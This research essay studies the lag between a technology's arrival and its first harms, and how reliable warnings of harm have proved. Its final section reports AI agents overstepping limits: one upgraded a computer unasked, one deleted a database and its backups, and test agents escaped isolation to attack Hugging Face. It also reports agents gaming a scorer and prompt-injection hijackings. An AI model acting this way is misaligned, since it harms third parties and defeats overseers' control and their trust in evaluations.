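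Most of the early American hijackers wanted to go to Cuba. In 1968 the authorities caught only 15% of hijackers within a year. Getting a weapon on board was also easy. In 1972, according to Koerner's *The Year of the Skyjacker*, people could walk from the kerb to the gate without showing a boarding pass, and airlines checked very few of them with metal detectors. From 5 January 1973, airlines had to search all passengers and hand luggage. Over the next four years, the authorities caught every hijacker of an American airliner.

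### Ransomware

The first known ransomware spread by post in 1989, when Joseph Popp, an American biologist, sent out about 20,000 floppy disks presented as containing information about AIDS. According to Purdue cyberTAP's *Viruses of the 80s*, after the user had started the computer 90 times, a program on the disk scrambled the names of the files and displayed a demand for $189, payable to a post office box in Panama. Victims could undo the damage fairly easily, and the scheme made little money. Popp was arrested but found unfit to stand trial.

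People had already held computer data to ransom by stealing the disks. *History and Evolution of Ransomware* (Nikkel, 2021) lists a $10,000 demand for 17 disks of sailing data from the America's Cup in Australia. It dates the theft to 1981, but Australia first hosted the competition in 1986–87, so the theft probably happened then.

In 1996 Adam Young and Moti Yung, two researchers at Columbia University, described a much stronger version of Popp's scheme in a paper that was not well received. The program would encrypt files with one key, but only the attacker would have the second key needed to unlock them, so nobody could find the second key by studying the program. They also expected victims to pay in electronic money, according to Kaspersky's *The ransomware saga*.

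Open Forum's *Your money or your digital life* argues that two things were still missing: a means of communication that was hard to monitor, and a way to collect money outside the regulated financial system. Tor, a network that hides who is talking to whom, provided the first in 2004, and Bitcoin, launched in 2009, provided the second.

Ransomware existed before Bitcoin. *Cryptographic ransomware encryption detection* (2023) notes that criminals had been collecting ransoms through premium-rate text messages and prepaid vouchers. Kaspersky calls 2007 to 2010 the "golden years" of programs that locked the victim's screen. Bitcoin made it practical to collect larger sums from anywhere in the world, and in 2013 a program called CryptoLocker combined it with strong encryption. Criminals used Bitcoin even though its payments are public and investigators can sometimes trace them, so they needed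 only partial anonymity.

### The lags compared

The table lists these three cases alongside the earlier ones. It uses a rough standard, under which a harm is common once police, doctors or newspapers treat it as a regular occurrence.

| Harm | Invention date | Access date | First recorded harm | Common by | Years from invention date | Years from access date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond trading on stolen telegraph signals | 1791 | 1823 | 1834 | No sign that it was | 43 | 11 |
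| Tapping of electric telegraph wires | 1837 | 1861 | 1864 | 1900 | 27 | 3 |
| Steamboat explosions | 1787 | 1811 | 1816 | 1830s | 29 | 5 |
| X-ray burns | 1895 | 1896 | 1896 | End of 1896 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| Deaths from X-rays | 1895 | 1896 | 1900 | 1911 | 5 | 4 |
| Car theft | 1886 | 1891 | 1896 | 1910s | 10 | 5 |
| Aircraft hijacking | 1903 | 1919 | 1931 | 1968 | 28 | 12 |
| Ozone loss from CFCs | 1928 | 1930 | 1985 | 1985 | 57 | 55 |
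| Internet worms | 1969 | 1986 | 1988 | About 2000 | 19 | 2 |
| Ransomware | 1975 | 1981 | 1989 | 2013 | 14 | 8 |
| Killings by militants' drones | 1930s | 2013 | 2016 | 2017 | About 80 | 3 |

Some of the access dates need explaining. The first steamboat reached the western rivers in 1811, Peugeot was starting to sell cars in 1891, and airlines began regular international passenger flights in 1919. Ransomware has two dates, one for the first popular home computer kit and one for the IBM PC. Drones also have two, one for radio-controlled models and one for DJI's cheap quadcopter. The stock market crash of 2010 is not in the table because automated trading developed gradually and has no clear starting date.

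The median delay is 27 years from the invention date but five from the access date. For much of the time after invention, therefore, hardly anyone could have misused the technology or been hurt by it. Ozone loss is the main exception, because CFCs went on sale almost immediately and the delay came from the chemistry and from how long scientists took to investigate.

In at least six of the eleven rows, the harm took longer to become common after the first case than it had taken to appear after the access date. Hijacking took 37 years to become common after the first case, and ransomware took about two decades after Popp's disks in 1989.

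These figures depend on the choice of starting date. The NZ Herald credits a Frenchman with the first petrol car, in 1883. The Autopian's *I think this may be the first mass-produced car with a frunk* also disputes Benz's claim, because Peugeot was selling far more cars by the time Benz built any in quantity. The Oldsmobile, in 1901, was the first car that a factory built at a rate of more than ten a week. Depending on the starting date, the theft of the baron's Peugeot in 1896 came 13, ten or five years after the arrival of the car, or five years before it.

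The date of the first recorded harm is no more certain. Thomas notes in *Conspicuous Depredation* that the Los Angeles police began recording car thefts in 1916, about 14 years before most other places. A historian who relied on police statistics would find car theft starting at different times in different cities only because their police began recording it at different times.

The table's most serious weakness is that it includes only cases where a technology caused a new kind of harm. Plenty of technologies never have, and they have no lag to measure, so the table can't show how likely a new technology is to cause harm. It probably also makes lags look too short, since a harm that takes a century to appear after a 1970s technology has not happened yet. The German doctor who estimated in 1911 how long X-rays took to kill had the same problem.

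### What sets the pace

How soon a new harm appears depends heavily on the number of users. Suppose a new device has 1,000 owners in its first year, the number doubles every year, and each owner has a one in 100,000 chance per year of using it for a crime. The first crime would probably come around the seventh year. In the fifteenth year there would be 16 million owners and about 160 crimes, even though the owners were no more dishonest than before and the crime was no easier.

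Cost and skill determine how many of those users could commit the crime. Islamic State's drone attacks multiplied once a beginner could fly a quadcopter. Similarly, ransomware developers began renting out ready-made kits, often with technical support, for a share of the takings. *Ransomware and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that this greatly increased the number of attacks, because people without technical skills could carry them out. Many of the programs were also fairly simple. *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (2018) cites a study of 1,359 samples from 15 families of ransomware, few of which had sophisticated ways of doing damage.

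Crimes that offenders can commit from a distance can spread much faster after the first case than crimes they must commit in person. A car thief has to go to each car, and car theft took around twenty years to become a national problem in the United States. Joseph Popp, who distributed an early form of ransomware in 1989, had to mail a floppy disk to every victim. The Morris worm reached thousands of computers in a night because it copied itself over the internet.

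How quickly a new harm appears also depends on what offenders stand to gain and their chance of keeping it. Stolen cars were valuable partly because their parts fitted other cars of the same model. Automobile and American Life describes how thieves preferred popular, mid-priced models and swapped radiators and whole engine blocks to disguise the cars they stole.

Sometimes a crime lacks only a complement, something it needs that the technology doesn't supply. In 1989, Popp had victims and a working program but no safe way to get paid. Hijackers needed somewhere to land without being arrested, and Cuba served that purpose for most of the 1960s. A missing complement can hold back a harm for decades, and then somebody may supply the complement for unrelated reasons. A long period without harm is therefore reassuring only if we know what is preventing the harm and expect that to continue.

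Some offenders get access to a technology before the public does. The baron's mechanic worked with cars when hardly anyone owned one, and the telegraph employees at Tours worked inside a network closed to everyone else. Hezbollah launched armed drones with Iran's help seven years before DJI sold its first Phantom. The first case of a new crime may therefore come from someone with unusual access, which would help explain why a wave of similar crimes doesn't always follow.

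The timing of accidents depends on how many people are exposed and how long the damage takes to show, not on whether anyone plans them or stands to gain. X-ray burns came years before X-ray cancers because the cancers took longer to develop.

### Theories of timing

The best-known criminological theory that bears on these delays is *routine activity theory*, which Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published in 1979. According to this theory, a crime happens when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. Grabosky applied these three factors to computer crime. If the theory is right, a new kind of crime should begin once all three conditions are met.

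The theory fits hijacking well. By the 1960s, some people wanted to reach Cuba, airliners could take them there, and nobody searched the passengers. The theory fits ransomware less neatly, since Popp had targets without guardians and still failed. One can call a target unsuitable if it has no way to pay, but then one can explain almost any delay afterwards by saying that the target was not suitable yet. The criminologist Paul Ekblom tried to make the theory more specific in *Gearing Up Against Crime* (1997), which adds the offender's tools and skills, the surroundings, and people who make a crime easier, such as buyers of stolen goods and careless owners.

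Cohen and Felson tested their theory on the rates of familiar crimes, and nobody seems to have tested whether it can predict when a new kind of crime will start. The hijacking studies come closest, because they show what happened when guardians arrived. Landes estimated that without the searches and the higher risk of arrest, there would have been 41 to 67 more American hijackings from 1973 to 1976, when 11 took place. He also considered whether hijacking was a worldwide fad that was ending anyway. He calculated that halving hijackings abroad would have been associated with 15–19% fewer in the United States during the peak years, whereas catching 80% of hijackers instead of 45% would have prevented 55–63% of the American ones.

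Dugan and colleagues reached a similar result using a different measure, the number of days between attempts. After metal detectors and police were introduced at checkpoints, attempts became less frequent only among hijackers who were not terrorists. It is hard to tell which measure caused the decline, because governments introduced six security measures in two and a half years.

Routine activity theory also leaves out imitation. In November 1971 a man using the name D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 and disappeared. Landes counts 17 imitators, all of whom failed. Dugan and colleagues summarise a 1986 study by Holden, which found that each successful American hijacking for extortion led to two more attempts on average, half of them within 44 days. It found no such effect for failed ones. If that is right, these hijackings could keep multiplying only while more than half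 of them succeeded.

### Harvests, arms races and waves

According to the criminologist Ken Pease, designers of new products often don't think about crime. Thieves discover this, a *crime harvest* follows, and then somebody adds protection that could have been there from the start. Mobile phones are the standard example. Ekblom, in *Future Imperfect*, also quotes Pease's remark that nobody recorded any car thefts in the 1850s. More recently, Bowers and Johnson, in *Facing the Future of Crime*, point to online banking and worry about smart speakers and doorbells. They argue that offenders exploit such products much faster than governments can pass laws.

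Cars went through the whole cycle, but the last stage took most of a century. Inventors were advertising car locks by 1905, but really effective protection became widespread only in the 1990s. Michigan Public's *Someone stole my truck* (2022) cites the economist Simon Field, who argued in 1993 that owners had little reason to pay for better security because insurers and taxpayers bore most of the cost of theft. We can therefore use the crime harvest to predict what is likely to follow a careless design, but not how long fixing it will take.

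The repair stage is also the best tested. Since July 2001, Australia has required every new car to have an electronic immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting without the right coded key. *Regulating crime prevention design into consumer products* reviews the evidence from before and after the requirement took effect.

| Thefts per 10,000 registered vehicles | 2000 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
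| Immobiliser that met the national standard | 29.0 | 20.5 |
| Other immobiliser | 52.8 | 34.8 |
| No immobiliser | 47.8 | 32.5 |

Cars with a standard immobiliser had 39% fewer thefts than cars with none in 2000, and 37% fewer in 2006. But the groups were not really comparable. Cars with a non-standard immobiliser had more thefts than cars with none, probably because owners of desirable cars or people in risky areas were keener to fit one, not because the device attracted thieves. There is less evidence for the harvest itself. A proper test would start with a list of new products, including those that thieves ignored, and nobody appears to have run one.

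Ekblom sees the crime harvest as one episode in an endless arms race, in which every protection eventually becomes obsolete. His examples include George Bliss, a nineteenth-century bank burglar who hid a thin wire under the dial of a safe, came back a night or two later, and read the combination's numbers from the marks on it. More than a century later, thieves recorded the radio signals that unlocked cars, and manufacturers responded with codes that changed after each use.

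These examples are anecdotes, and Ekblom himself wrote in 1997 that little was known systematically about how offenders develop new methods and pass them on. The arms race can also be slow, or stop. Australian immobilisers lost hardly any of their relative advantage in six years. Hijackers had stopped parachuting with ransoms by the end of 1972, after a run of failures and a change to aircraft doors that made the jump more dangerous.

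The most ambitious theory comes from McQuade, in *Technology-enabled Crime, Policing and Security*. He thinks that crimes pass through three stages. A *new* crime is rare and baffling, and may not even be illegal. As others copy and vary it, it becomes an *adaptive* crime, which police recognise but don't fully understand. In the end it is an *ordinary* crime, with its own laws and statistics. McQuade calls the rise and fall of such a crime a *technology crime wave* and proposes a formula for its size:

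Magnitude = (complexity × intensity × diffusion) / (recognition × understanding)

Intensity covers the damage and the public outrage, and diffusion is how often and how widely the crime occurs. McQuade gives no units for any of the five quantities and says researchers would still have to collect the data, so his theory is untested. The formula also seems to count poor understanding twice. He defines a complex crime as one that experts can't explain to each other, so poor understanding both raises the numerator and lowers the denominator.

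One of McQuade's main examples, Cooper's 1971 hijacking of an airliner, doesn't fit either. Congress had made aircraft hijacking a federal crime in 1961, with a minimum sentence of 20 years and a maximum of death, and by 1971 there had been dozens of cases a year for three years. McQuade nevertheless writes that there was no word for the crime and no law against it when Cooper committed it. Cooper's parachute was new, but under McQuade's scheme that made the hijacking an adaptive crime.

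## How often were new harms foreseen, and how often did feared harms never come?

New harms have typically appeared about five years after people got access to a technology, but a forecaster who knows this still has to work out what the harm will be. In several of the earlier cases, someone predicted the harm. We can grade such a warning by who gave it, how precise it was, and whether anyone acted on it in time. A fully precise warning would include the type of harm, who would cause it, what it would affect, how large it would be, and when it would come.

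| Harm | Who foresaw it | What they got right | What they missed or left open | Action before the first serious case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tapping of telegraph wires | California's lawmakers, 1862 | Type | Scale and date | A law, two years before the first conviction |
| Deaths from X-rays | Nobody on record (early warnings were about burns) | Nothing | Cancer | Little |
| Ozone loss from CFCs | Two chemists, 1974 | Type and cause | Place and speed of the worst loss | Some countries banned CFCs in spray cans |
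| Internet worms | Novelists from 1970, Xerox researchers by 1982 | Type | Scale and date | None across the Internet |
| Profitable ransomware | Two cryptographers, 1996 | Type, encryption method, electronic payment | Scale and date | Little |
| Militants' armed drones | Arms control specialists, 2004–05 | Type | Main attackers, main targets, date | Little |

The forecasters mostly predicted the right type of harm, but none gave a date. The people who ran the technology often knew about more specific dangers. Steamboat crews knew that low water was dangerous, and computer companies had reportedly known for years about the flaws that the Morris worm used. But both groups had lived with these weaknesses for a long time without a disaster. Novelists could imagine the disaster but couldn't fix the technology. Lawmakers rarely acted before there were victims, and California's wiretapping law is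 the only clear exception in the table.

### Why warnings lead to nothing

In 1936 the American sociologist Robert Merton published *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, which lists five reasons why people's actions have results they didn't expect. They may not know enough. They may make an error, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want an immediate result so much that they ignore any others. They may feel that their values require an action, whatever its results. Finally, a public prediction may change people's behaviour in a way that stops the prediction from coming true.

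The earlier cases show several reasons why people failed to avoid harm. Thomas Midgley couldn't have known what CFCs would do to ozone. Unix users wrongly thought they were safe because they didn't swap disks. Steamboat crews kept their fires burning at the dock to save time, and some X-ray workers saw their injuries as a sacrifice for science. A warning directly helps only people who don't know about a danger. The steamboat crews already knew and still had a reason to hurry.

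In his foreword to the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote about governments that were surprised despite having plenty of information. SKMurphy's blog post *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes his remark that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A possibility that nobody has studied looks strange and therefore unlikely, so nobody sees a need to study it. As a result, planners assume its probability is low without ever working it out.

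Schelling also described alarms that go off so often that someone disconnects them, and dangers that everyone assumes someone else is handling. These problems are harder to fix than a failure of imagination. Most unfamiliar dangers really are improbable, so a planner who takes them seriously still has to choose which ones to spend money on.

### Airliners as weapons

On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda hijackers flew two airliners into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon. A fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. Hundreds of earlier hijackings were a poor guide to these, because most of the earlier hijackers wanted to go somewhere or to bargain, and they needed the passengers alive.

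The idea of crashing an airliner into a building wasn't new in 2001. In 1974 Samuel Byck shot two pilots at Baltimore's airport, hoping to crash their airliner into the White House. Tom Clancy's novel *Debt of Honor* (1994) ends with a Boeing 747 crashing into the Capitol. The 9/11 Commission's report lists several more warnings in its chapter "Foresight—and Hindsight". Algerian hijackers seized an airliner in 1994 and may have meant to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. The next year, a man involved in a plot to bomb airliners told Philippine police that he and an accomplice had discussed flying a plane into the CIA's headquarters. In August 1998, American intelligence agencies heard that some Libyans wanted to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center, but they couldn't confirm it.

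*The Sociology and Psychology of Terrorism* (Hudson, 1999), a study from the research division of the Library of Congress, came closest to predicting the September 11 attacks. CBS News' *'99 Report Warned Of Suicide Hijacking* quotes its warning that al-Qaeda suicide bombers might crash an aircraft full of explosives into the Pentagon, the CIA or the White House. Hudson was right about the type of attack, the attackers and one of the targets, two years ahead. He gave no date, and the real hijackers needed no explosives because the planes carried enough fuel. He also presented this as only one of several ways al-Qaeda might take revenge for an American air strike on its camps.

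Officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considered a suicide hijacking that same summer and judged it unlikely. They thought al-Qaeda would hijack a plane to negotiate the release of prisoners, which the hijackers couldn't do if they killed themselves. That was a sensible inference from past hijackings, and it was also the kind of error Merton described. Military planners fit Schelling's description even more closely. They dropped a proposed exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas hits the Pentagon, partly because it seemed too unrealistic.

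Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism chief, took the threat of aircraft as weapons seriously. In 1998 he ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a stolen jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. It ended with no clear answer about what anyone could do. Clarke told the 9/11 Commission that he got the idea more from Tom Clancy's novels than from intelligence reports. But when he asked his superiors, a week before the September 11 attacks, to imagine Americans killed by terrorists, he spoke of hundreds of dead rather than thousands. A joint inquiry by Congress concluded that seven years of information about aircraft as weapons had led to no specific assessment and no joint response.

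Clarke argued in his defence that another warning about suicide hijackings would have been lost among tens of thousands of others, or perhaps hundreds of thousands. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 50,000 warnings concern real plots, and that analysts recognise nine of those ten and wrongly flag only 1% of the rest. They would flag 9 warnings of real plots and about 500 false alarms, so even with analysts this accurate, each flagged warning would have less than a 2% chance of being real.

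The 9/11 Commission replied that analysts could have narrowed the search. Anyone who worked through the plot from al-Qaeda's side would have seen that it needed a suicidal pilot able to fly a large jet, so the agencies could have asked for reports of suspicious flight students. In July 2001 an FBI report from Arizona described such students, and in August agents arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved oddly at a flight school in Minnesota. The argument is good, but it is easier to make in hindsight. In 2000 the analysts would have had to do the same work for many other plots, each with its own warning signs.

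Some precautions didn't require anyone to foresee the September 11 plot. Stronger cockpit doors would have made most kinds of hijacking harder, and a commission under Vice President Al Gore had already criticised passenger screening, though it didn't mention suicide attacks. Schelling had written that people can't rise to an occasion until they are sure it has come, and by then it is usually too late. The passengers on the fourth plane heard about the other aircraft by telephone, concluded that this was no ordinary hijacking, and fought back.

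### Counting the false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two large collections of environmental and health hazards. The first, from 2001, included X-rays, asbestos and the gases that damage the ozone layer. In every case study in that volume, an early warning was not acted on in time. This is weaker support for acting on warnings sooner than it seems, because the agency chose hazards that had already done harm, which ruled out false alarms. The editors did ask industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, but received none they considered suitable.

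For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, many of them from a few books by critics of regulation. They confirmed only four, requiring both that regulators had acted against the suspected risk and that later evidence gave "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk didn't exist. Hansen and Tickner later retold the study in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, for the agency's second volume.

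| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm without any regulation | 11 |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 |
| Reducing the risk created or would have created another | 6 |
| Confirmed false alarm | 4 |

The figure of four in 88 shows how often critics of regulation could back up a complaint under a strict standard, not how often warnings turn out to be wrong. Among the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner classified as either real or false, one in eight was false. The 11 unregulated alarms matter too, because a feared harm that never comes is a false alarm whether or not anyone passed a rule. They include the claims that coffee causes pancreatic cancer and that the measles vaccine causes autism. Adding all 11 would raise the false share to about a third, but that would be too high, because one of them is the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive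 device that did injure women.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that Hansen and colleagues called many risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. In some cases they treated a regulator's deliberately cautious assumption as a measurement, or an ambiguous statistical link as a proven cause. Cox's objection weakens the figure of 28, but it mostly moves cases into the unsettled group rather than showing that they were false alarms.

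The standard for a false alarm is also very hard to meet, because evidence of safety builds up slowly. By the time of the review, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in people. Another difficulty is that a warning can be right about the type of harm but exaggerate its scale. American government scientists found that acid rain had damaged some high mountain forests but that most forests showed no known harm. Hansen and Tickner fairly count it as a real risk, but that does little to show whether the warnings were exaggerated.

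A different list of warnings gives a very different answer. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book by the sociologist Allan Mazur, who followed up 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 about the health risks of technology. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42%) false. The two studies differ even on particular cases. Resources calls the 1959 American scare over traces of weedkiller on cranberries a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner leave it unsettled.

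Mazur also looked for signs that could have helped people at the time judge which warnings were true. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. The amount of press coverage made no difference. CFCs fit this pattern, since two university chemists published the warning in a scientific journal. The pesticide DDT fits less well, because Rachel Carson, the writer who made its danger famous, did not work at a research institution.

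### Safe food and a missing epidemic

Food irradiation is one of the four confirmed false alarms. It uses gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams to kill insects and bacteria in food. In 1963 the US government allowed it for wheat, potatoes and canned bacon. Five years later it withdrew permission for bacon because animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It allowed no further foods until the 1980s. People also worried that radiation would create new cancer-causing chemicals in the food.

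Researchers had trouble testing whether irradiated food was safe. They couldn't isolate every chemical, and when they irradiated food at very high doses to get a safety margin, the animals refused to eat it. In 1981 the World Health Organization reviewed the studies and concluded that food irradiated below a certain dose was safe. Later reviews reached the same conclusion. It applies only to people who eat the food, because there is less evidence on the safety of the workers who irradiate it.

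The artificial sweetener saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and from 1977 the United States required a warning on products that contained it. Scientists later found that saccharin caused the cancer through a mechanism that doesn't seem to operate in people. Regulators in 1977 had no way of knowing this, so their decision was reasonable even though they were wrong about the risk.

The costliest of the four shows what acting on a false alarm can involve, although it did not concern a new technology. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of swine flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19. Some experts also believed that epidemics came every eleven years, as in 1946, 1957 and 1968, although by that rule the next was due in 1979. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole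 country.

The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine when the government suspended the programme in December. By then, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was more common among vaccinated people than unvaccinated people.

Even so, the decision may have been a good one. The vaccine budget was $135 million, and the 1968 epidemic had cost the country an estimated $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented all of that loss, a 3.5% chance of a similar epidemic would have justified the spending. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, which would have avoided most of the harm. Officials thought they couldn't distribute it fast enough, and the committee never properly debated the idea.

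### The year-2000 bug

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. In 2000, a program that worked out ages by subtraction would have calculated that someone born in 1950 was minus 50 years old. Programmers knew about the problem decades ahead, and in 1993 the consultant Peter de Jager brought it to wide attention with an article called "Doomsday 2000". Unlike most forecasts of harm, this one had an exact date. People disagreed about how serious the failures would be, with predictions ranging from a few wrong bills to the failure of power grids and banks.

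Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion worldwide fixing the Year 2000 computer bug. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, but the bug did cause some failures. At an English hospital, a computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

The Y2K repairs may have prevented a disaster, or there may never have been one to prevent. Programmers found and fixed many real faults beforehand, which supports the first view. But Italy, South Korea and many small businesses did much less and had few problems. This comparison isn't conclusive, because late starters often used software that American companies had already repaired, and many depended less on old computers. A small firm could also wait for something to break and then fix it, which would have been reckless for a bank.

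Most likely, the faults were real, the worst predictions were wrong, and some of the money was wasted. Nobody can say how much, because nobody left a comparable set of banks or power stations unrepaired. The bug also fits the last item on Merton's list. If a prediction of disaster persuades people to prevent the disaster, the forecaster looks foolish even though the warning helped.

### Scenarios for 2025

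Forecasters rarely go back and check their own forecasts. Merrill and Weber (2025), in *Cybersecurity futures 2025*, did so for four scenarios that researchers at Berkeley and a partner institute had written in 2018. In one, quantum computers spread to criminal networks. In another, people used several digital identities to escape constant measurement. In the third, the Internet split between countries that left it to large technology firms and countries that controlled it themselves. In the last, companies handed their security to an AI network that repaired flaws and watched everyone.

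Merrill and Weber credit the scenarios with correctly predicting that technology would advance in sudden jumps, as generative AI did, and that governments would treat chips and AI as strategic assets. These predictions are fairly broad and were much easier to get right than any of the four stories.

Merrill and Weber call the scenarios' failure on ransomware an "unacceptable miss". By 2018 ransomware had been common for about five years, so this harm already had a record. The researchers had concentrated on new technology, but ransomware grew because criminals found a better business model, renting out attack kits.

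Merrill and Weber judge themselves less strictly on attacks through a trusted supplier, which they list among the things they couldn't have seen. But in June 2017, attackers had already spread a destructive program called NotPetya through updates to Ukrainian accounting software. Merton tells of a horseman who was thrown and said he was dismounting. Merrill and Weber are much more honest than that, but they chose in 2025 which claims to grade and how strictly.

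### The predictions nobody kept

A history of harms can show how many of them somebody foresaw. That figure makes forecasters look much better than the share of their predictions that came true. If enough people predict enough disasters, somebody will have foreseen almost every disaster that happens, even if nearly all the predictions are wrong.

Suppose specialists make 1,000 predictions of new harms and 20 come true. A historian who later searches for the predictions finds 15 of those 20, because people quoted them after the event. Few people have reason to revisit the other 980, and the historian finds only 5 of them. Since 15 of the 20 predictions found came true, the specialists seem to have been right 75% of the time, when the true figure is 2%.

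We remember the stories about computer viruses and the early reports on armed drones because the harms they described came about. Nobody has counted the dangerous machines in 1970s science fiction that never hurt anyone in real life. Wohlstetter saw the same bias in histories of Pearl Harbor. As SKMurphy quotes her, memories of the "noise", meaning the irrelevant and misleading evidence, fade first, and the true signals then look obvious.

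The bias can also run the other way. Somebody who wants to show that people panic about technology will collect scares that came to nothing, as the critics whom Hansen and colleagues checked had done. The best protection is to write down all the predictions before anyone knows how they turned out. Mazur's 31 cases come nearest to this, because he took them from a book by Edward Lawless instead of choosing them himself. The book was published in 1977, when many of the cases were still in dispute. But even if they were a fair sample of such controversies, there are so few that the true rate of valid warnings could be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. Lawless also listed only warnings that had caused a public row, so a list made the same way in 1987 would have left out the Xerox report on worms.

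## Which new kinds of harm has AI already brought, and were they predicted?

Two groups of experts listed possible AI harms in 2018 and 2019, when few of those harms had happened. Their lists are fairer to judge than predictions found after a disaster. Judging them requires a record of what has happened since, so the table gives the earliest well-documented case for each of five kinds of harm and applies Wall's test to them.

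| Harm | First documented case | What would remain without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated sexual images | Late 2017 | Fakes that took skill and hours of photo editing |
| Cloned-voice fraud | March 2019 | Impostors who can act |
| Harm linked to long chatbot conversations | December 2021 | Harmful influence from other people |
| Instructions that hijack an AI system | September 2022 | Nothing, though databases have a similar weakness |
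| AI agents damaging systems unasked | Autumn 2024 | Software faults and human blunders |

*Deepfakes*, videos in which software swaps one person's face for another's, spread on the website Reddit in late 2017. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), the earlier of the two lists, mentions that this happened while it was being written, and that people used the software to make adult videos, among other things. People had been pasting faces onto naked bodies for decades, so AI has made an old offence quick and easy. In January 2026, Britain's media regulator opened an investigation after people used the chatbot Grok to produce large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women.

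The first reported fraud with a cloned voice took place in March 2019. The head of a British energy firm sent €220,000 to a supposed supplier after a phone call from someone he took to be his German boss. The firm's insurer believed that criminals had used software to copy the boss's voice, but no recording of the call seems to have been found, so the caller may have been a good mimic. Impostors used the telephone long before AI, but they could imitate only some voices.

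On Christmas Day 2021, a young man with a crossbow broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, which had encouraged him. In March 2023, a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had spent six weeks discussing his fears about the climate with a chatbot named Eliza. It is hard to know what either man would have done without AI. Hundreds of millions of people now use chatbots, and some of them would have harmed themselves or others anyway, so a list of such cases can't show how many the chatbots caused.

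Instructions that hijack an AI system are the clearest example of a new kind of harm. In September 2022, Twitter users took over an automated account that promoted remote work. They replied to it with their own instructions, and it followed them. Researchers soon showed that instructions hidden on a web page could hijack a chatbot that read the page. These attacks work only on systems that read text and act on it. The closest older attack dates from the 1990s, when hackers began typing database commands into web forms that expected a name or a password.

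The first serious damage from hidden instructions is harder to date. OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025), an entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, labels one news article about these attacks as a report of actual harm and another as a report of a risk only.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses tools such as a browser or a terminal to carry out a task over many steps. In autumn 2024, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, asked an agent to find his desktop computer on the network. The agent found it, then upgraded its operating system without being asked and left the computer unable to start. A more damaging case occurred in April 2026 at PocketOS, which sells software to car-rental firms. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) reports that a coding agent on a routine task deleted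 the company's main database and then its backups, within seconds. Employees have also deleted databases, but rarely as a shortcut to finishing another task.

These harms appeared soon after people got access to the technology. Companies were selling voice cloning in early 2018, about a year before the first known fraud. Selected developers got access to the language model behind the Twitter account in 2020, two years before users hijacked the account. Hobbyists were running simple agents by spring 2023. The older harms took a median of five years to appear after the access date, but any slower harms from AI can't have appeared yet.

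### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an AI system of unknown origin had broken into its computers. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that the system was its own. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* quotes OpenAI as calling the event "unprecedented", and Hugging Face's chief executive thought it was "possibly the first of its kind".

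OpenAI had been testing how well several models could exploit security flaws, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they got online, exchanged messages and attacked other companies' systems. The worst attacks took place between 11 and 13 July. The models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on the market, but an unreleased research model did most of the damage.

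OpenAI asked METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Redwood Research to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. They found that 1,200 agents had sent 70,000 messages and that 700 of those agents had taken part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find that a few agents had escaped.

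The agents' written reasoning shows that most of them joined the break-in to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Press reports usually described it as an attempt to steal the answers, but METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce an answer to any task by cheating. The agents expected the scorer to reject answers obtained this way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found its answer, so breaking into another company did not improve the agents' scores.

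The test was part of the problem, because OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those may have no solution. These 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI also gave some agents far more computing effort than its customers can buy, and the agents rarely gave up. During earlier training, the research model had cheated in increasingly complex ways, and the training had rewarded some of that cheating.

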